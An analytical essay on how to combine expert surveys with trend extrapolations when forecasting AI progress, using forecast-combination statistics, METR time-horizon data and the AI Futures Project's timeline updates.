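Suppose scores scatter by 10 points and the two forecasts differ by 5. Reducing the standard error to 0.25, barely enough to tell 0 from 0.5, takes 64 outcomes. If the forecasts differ by 10 points, it takes 16. Bram and Ludvigson had 59 quarterly forecasts and still could not show that a 10% cut in error was not due to chance.

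AI has far fewer than 64 independent outcomes to test forecasts against. Grace has run four rounds of the researcher survey, and its main question, about HLMI, has no outcome yet. The rounds are also hard to treat as one series because the respondents keep changing. Alexander reports that only 45 of the roughly 740 people who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. AI has reached some of the survey's narrower milestones, but most of those have no trend line to compare with the survey answers.

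Short-range survey forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but the questions change as benchmarks saturate. AI Digest's 2026 survey asks about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which did not exist when the 2025 survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel began only in mid-2025, so its track record is short.

Adding more benchmarks to each survey would help less than one might think, because their results move together. If every pair of outcomes in a year has correlation ρ, then n of them carry as much information as

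n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth 1.8 independent outcomes and a hundred are worth 1.98. The total can never pass 2, however many questions the organisers add. At that rate, 16 independent outcomes would take eight years and 64 would take 32.

### Data that would make the test possible

Survey organisers could publish a trend forecast beside every survey median, made on the day the survey opens by a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise, whoever compares the two later has to choose the rule already knowing the outcome, and the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time can decide which method does better. Publishing both a fast and a slow trend forecast would also show whether respondents can tell which trend applies, which may be the most useful thing they could know.

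They also need to ask the same question repeatedly. A panel that answers every month could forecast the top score on the Epoch index three months ahead, and do so every quarter for years. Year-ahead forecasts matter more to most users, but if made every quarter they overlap, so one surprise affects four of them.

Sarma and colleagues call for something close to this: frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each type of forecaster's accuracy. For the test of incremental value, the questions should also have unrelated causes. Factory output, company revenue, robotics and mathematics all bear on AI, but a surprise in one may not mean a surprise in the others. If that lowered the correlation to 0.2, each year could provide up to five independent outcomes, and collecting 16 would take a little over three years.

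Some of the material for this comparison already exists. Metaculus has years of crowd forecasts on AI questions, and METR still provides its original time-horizon estimates, analysis code, and raw data. A researcher could rebuild the trend as it looked on a past date and compare it with the crowd's forecast from that day, much as Croushore did with consumer spending. The main obstacle is that METR did not measure every model, so a trend fitted to the ones it chose may differ from the trend forecasters were trying to predict.

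## When do surveys add information, and how can the two be combined?

Too few outcomes are known so far to measure how much weight forecasters should give an AI survey relative to a trend line. Those who have both must still choose a weight for the survey, and ignoring it means setting that weight to zero. Statistical theory gives the best weight if they know how large each forecast's errors are and how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated.

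### The best weight on two forecasts

Bates and Granger published the formula in 1969, in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They mixed two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, used past errors to set the weights, and found that the mixture could be more accurate than either set. The survey's best weight is

w = (h² − ρhs) ÷ (h² + s² − 2ρhs)

and the hard-data forecast gets the rest, 1 − w. Here h and s are the standard deviations of the errors of the hard-data forecast and the survey, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The formula assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. Economists estimate the same weight, which they call λ, when they run an encompassing regression.

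Suppose the hard-data forecast has an error variance of 4 and the survey has one of 9, so h is 2, s is 3 and hs is 6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, then

w = (4 − 0.2 × 6) ÷ (4 + 9 − 2 × 0.2 × 6) = 2.8 ÷ 10.6 ≈ 0.26

The combined forecast has an error variance of about 3.3, compared with 4 for the hard data alone. That cuts the typical error by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, even though the survey is much less accurate than the hard data. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

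| Correlation of errors | Survey's best weight | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

The survey's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals h ÷ s, here two thirds, and turns negative above that. A negative weight puts the combined forecast outside the range between the two. If the trend forecast is 170 on the Epoch index and the survey forecast is 165, a survey weight of −0.24 gives a combined forecast of 171.2. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why a negative weight can make sense. The two forecasts mostly miss in the same direction, and the survey misses by more. A survey forecast below the trend therefore suggests that both are too low, and the gap between them roughly indicates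 how far to raise the trend forecast.

Such weights are very sensitive to the correlation, however. If the standard deviations were 2 for the indicator forecast and 2.1 for the survey, the survey's best weight would be 0.26 at a correlation of 0.90 and −0.65 at 0.98. No AI survey has a record long enough to tell those correlations apart. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero to make the weights more stable, but Radchenko and colleagues found that a different cut-off often works better. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

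AI forecasts also violate the formula's assumption that errors average zero, because surveys and trend lines have both tended to be too low since 2024. Radchenko and colleagues discuss a version that allows for predictable errors. If, in the example with a correlation of 0.2, the trend is usually 2 points too low and the survey 5 points too low, the survey's best weight falls from 0.26 to −0.16. A shared bias can therefore lower the survey's weight as a high correlation can. The forecaster could instead add each forecast's average error back to it before combining the two, but that works only if the bias persists. Ang and colleagues found that correcting inflation surveys in this way made the forecasts worse.

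### Why equal weights often win

In practice, a plain average of forecasts is often more accurate than one with estimated weights. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research on this "forecast combination puzzle". In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a simple equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that Bates and Granger's weights still perform poorly on real data.

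*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, traces the problem to estimating the weights. Error in an estimated weight adds to the error of the combined forecast. If the weight is estimated from separate data, the added variance is the squared standard error of the weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts.

In the example, that gap has a variance of 10.6. Using a weight of one half instead of the best weight, 0.26, adds (0.5 − 0.26)² × 10.6, or about 0.6, to the expected squared error. An estimated weight adds more than that if its standard error exceeds 0.24, the distance between the best weight and one half. Getting the standard error that low takes about six independent outcomes. If ten correlated benchmarks a year provide as much information as 1.8 independent outcomes, collecting the equivalent of six takes about three years, and the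 relationship between the survey and the trend may have changed by then.

Equal weights can be worse than ignoring the survey, though. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging the survey with the trend raises the variance from 4 to 5.7. Claeskens and colleagues quote a compromise from Smith and Wallis that weights each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error and ignores the correlation. That gives the survey a weight of 4 ÷ 13, or 0.31. At a correlation of 0.2, the result is almost as good as with the best weight, but at 0.8 the variance is 4.8, still worse than the trend alone.

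### Experts who have read the same charts

How much a survey adds depends mostly on whether its respondents know anything the trend leaves out. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that people who combine opinions should combine the evidence behind them, counting shared evidence once. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and Beatrice 3 in 10, so both put the chance of heads at 0.3. Together they have seen 110 tosses, or fewer if they watched some of the same ones.

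A variation on this example shows how averaging can go wrong. Suppose Ahmed has seen 100 tosses with 50 heads. Beatrice saw the same 100 tosses and then 20 more, all heads. Beatrice's estimate is 70 out of 120, or 0.58, and it already includes everything Ahmed knows. Averaging their estimates gives 0.54, because it counts the shared tosses twice and halves the effect of the new ones.

If an AI expert starts from the published trend and adds information from inside a laboratory, averaging the expert's forecast with the trend gives too much weight to the trend, which it already includes. If the expert adds only a hunch, averaging gives the trend too little weight. Radchenko and colleagues note that when one forecast is another plus random noise, the noisier one should get a weight of zero. Both kinds of expert can give the same number, so a forecaster needs their reasons to tell them apart.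 Survey organisers could make this easier by showing respondents the trend forecast and asking how far they would move it, and why.

Surveying more people helps little if they rely on the same information. If individual errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of ten experts has 64% of the error variance of one expert, and the average of a thousand has 60%. Ignoring the correlation also makes the combined forecast overconfident, as Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) found in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* when they combined 85 forecasters' answers to 180 questions. Their method, which models the correlations, had a better Brier score than methods that treated the forecasters as independent. But it needs many answered questions from the same people. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* warns that with a short record,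 errors in estimating skill and correlation can cancel the benefit.

Forecasters can also use the two kinds of evidence for different parts of the problem, relying on measurements where historical data exist and on expert judgment for the rest.

### Asking only for the link that has no history

Benchmarks can show that an AI does research tasks well, but no past data show how much such an AI would speed up AI progress. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about the link between benchmark performance and faster AI progress.

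For the main question, participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Participants then estimated this chance again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was then 20.5%, and the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

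METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement, but nearly all of the change would come from superforecasters revising their forecasts. The experts either already expected AI to reach that level or thought it would provide little evidence about acceleration. Both groups thought a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, would give them little information, since many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027.

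Turning a conditional answer into a forecast requires the probability that the condition will be met, which trend data can help estimate. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AI would reach a one-month horizon in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in June 2027 at 131 days, and in early 2028 at 196 days. Suppose a forecaster concludes from this that the condition has an 80% chance of being met in time. Combining that with the superforecasters' 18% if it is met and an invented 3% if it isn't gives a probability of 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 3%, or 15%.

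The weak point of this calculation is that the measurement doesn't closely match the condition. The 12-hour figure is a 50% horizon, measured mostly on software problems that a computer can check. Beating researchers at open-ended projects is much harder, and the forecaster has to judge how much later AI will do it.

Conditional questions can also show that a disagreement has little to do with the pace of AI. The pilot asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert put the probability of each event above 18%, while the median superforecaster put it below 0.5%. When asked to assume that AI progress sped up threefold or even tenfold, both groups raised their estimates, but the gap remained. Superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention, so better measurements of AI progress would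 probably not have changed their minds.

All these figures are fragile. The median of eight answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so one person can shift it a lot. METR chose the experts for their research or forecasting experience and says they do not represent the field. Some participants also seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

### Putting judged numbers into a measured model

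The AI Futures Project puts people's judgements inside a simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the current version, which predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become far better than people at almost all mental work. The model originally used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute automating coding would take. The forecasters had to judge how fast the horizon was doubling and how long it would need to be for AI to automate coding.

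In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues changed both judgements. Kokotajlo adopted the faster doubling time and lowered the requirement for automating coding from an 80% horizon of three working years to one. The table shows how each change affects a plain extrapolation from a 3-hour horizon.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | 5.0 years |
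| 4 months | 3 working years | 3.7 years |
| 4 months | 1 working year | 3.1 years |

In the full model, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's new estimates gave some support for the faster doubling time. The shorter requirement was based on how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed, and in the table that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

By August the group doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to automated coding, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the speed-up, Kokotajlo used a factor of 2 today and 20 at full automation, with the gain (the factor minus one) doubling every five months. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to spring 2028.

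The model's forecast failed in November, when Lifland and colleagues inferred an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given that less than a 4% chance. The 2025 version had predicted automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before full automation, an assumption that now looks mistaken.

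Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model's parameters but discarding the simulated futures that did not match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median remaining simulation, by February 2027 a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May made the date later. A simpler extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. All the forecasters moved to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given an even chance of reaching this point before 2029.

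Filtering treats the 1.7 as a fact, but that figure is calculated from two uncertain METR estimates, that the overall pace doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). METR also thought an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 was possible, which would give 1.2 or 2.4 with the same 80% share.

A forecaster who believed the 4% should have weighed it against METR's finding. If that finding was five times as likely under a true speed-up of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one, Bayes' rule raises the 4% to only about 17%. The finding would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%. Accepting the 1.7 outright therefore implies that the group had little confidence in its own model, and the group does discuss several ways the model could be wrong in its post. If so, the surviving simulations also deserve caution, because they come from the extreme tail of the same model.

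Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but thinks people have updated their views too quickly. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Automating other work may depend on work outside a laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields, and METR's evidence does not bear on how long that takes. Tadepalli also considers growth in compute for experiments a likely cause of the speed-up, which METR's finding about *training* compute does not rule out.

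### Having people decide whether a trend has broken

People can also judge whether a trend has changed, while trend lines supply the numerical forecasts. Wang and colleagues cite structural breaks as a common reason to combine forecasts, because some methods adapt to a change faster than others.

Epoch AI's two lines show how this could work. The index rises 6 points a year on the line for older models and 14 on the newer one. A forecaster who thinks the two lines are equally likely to hold should predict a rise of 10 points, although the actual rise will probably be about 4 points higher or lower.

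Experts' opinions about a break in a trend matter most in the first months after the break. Suppose the faster trend is real, new scores land exactly on its line, and scores typically scatter by 3 points around either line. One forecaster has no opinion and starts at a 50% chance that the faster trend is real. Another trusts a survey of experts and starts at their estimate of 80%.

| Time since the possible break | No survey | With the survey |
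|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 80% |
| After six months | 71% | 91% |
| After a year | 97% | 99% |

After a year, the scores leave little uncertainty, and the survey adds almost no information. A survey that takes 18 months to publish is therefore no use for this purpose, however good its respondents are.

Respondents also have to notice a break in the trend, and their record of doing so is poor. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts still matched the seven-month doubling time, more than a year after the faster trend began. People with access to unreleased models might do better, but nobody has published a scored series of their forecasts.

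Forecasters can also look for a change of pace by comparing a written scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) does this for the scenario's numerical predictions and gives each a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. In February 2026, it put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July a preliminary update put it at about 75%.

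The accuracy of the scenario's predictions varied widely. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario predicted that leading companies would reach that level in June.

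The overall figure depends on how one averages these. Averaging by category gives 58–66%. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider a worse indicator. They again chose the weights by judgment, and they were grading a scenario they helped write.

If the 65% is applied to the rest of the scenario, the final phase, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But this assumes that progress will stay behind the scenario by the same proportion. In February, AI's contribution to software research was behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of that contribution in early 2025. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged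 the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario.

### The case against combining

A model that combines hard indicators with expert opinion can make guesses look like measurements. The physicist titotal criticised the models behind the AI 2027 scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal thought they lacked both a strong conceptual basis and validation against data, and feared that precise yearly forecasts would "cement overconfidence". The modellers replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they used other evidence too.

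The scenario's time-horizon graph supports some of titotal's concern. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published. The published curve contained an error, so readers who checked progress against it would have thought AI was well behind schedule.

Still, the model's explicit numbers let people see that it had failed, whereas nobody could have scored a vague statement that AI might soon speed up research. The model also shows by how many months each judgement shifts the forecast date, as in the table of Kokotajlo's inputs. The main danger is that people will quote the final date without the judgements behind it.

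Double counting is harder to fix. In August, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the time-horizon, programmer and revenue methods gave nearly the same date. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs to all three, and had set the programmers' doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The group acknowledges in the update that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple programmer model before choosing inputs.

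The November forecasts share even more evidence, since they draw on METR's estimate, staff reports of their own speed-up and Anthropic's record of automated tasks, all of which concern one company. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, so outsiders can't work out how far these sources overlap. Overlap reduces the benefit of averaging, which cuts the typical error of five equally good forecasts by 55% if their errors are independent but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Several methods that all point to 2027 may therefore be little more accurate than a single method.
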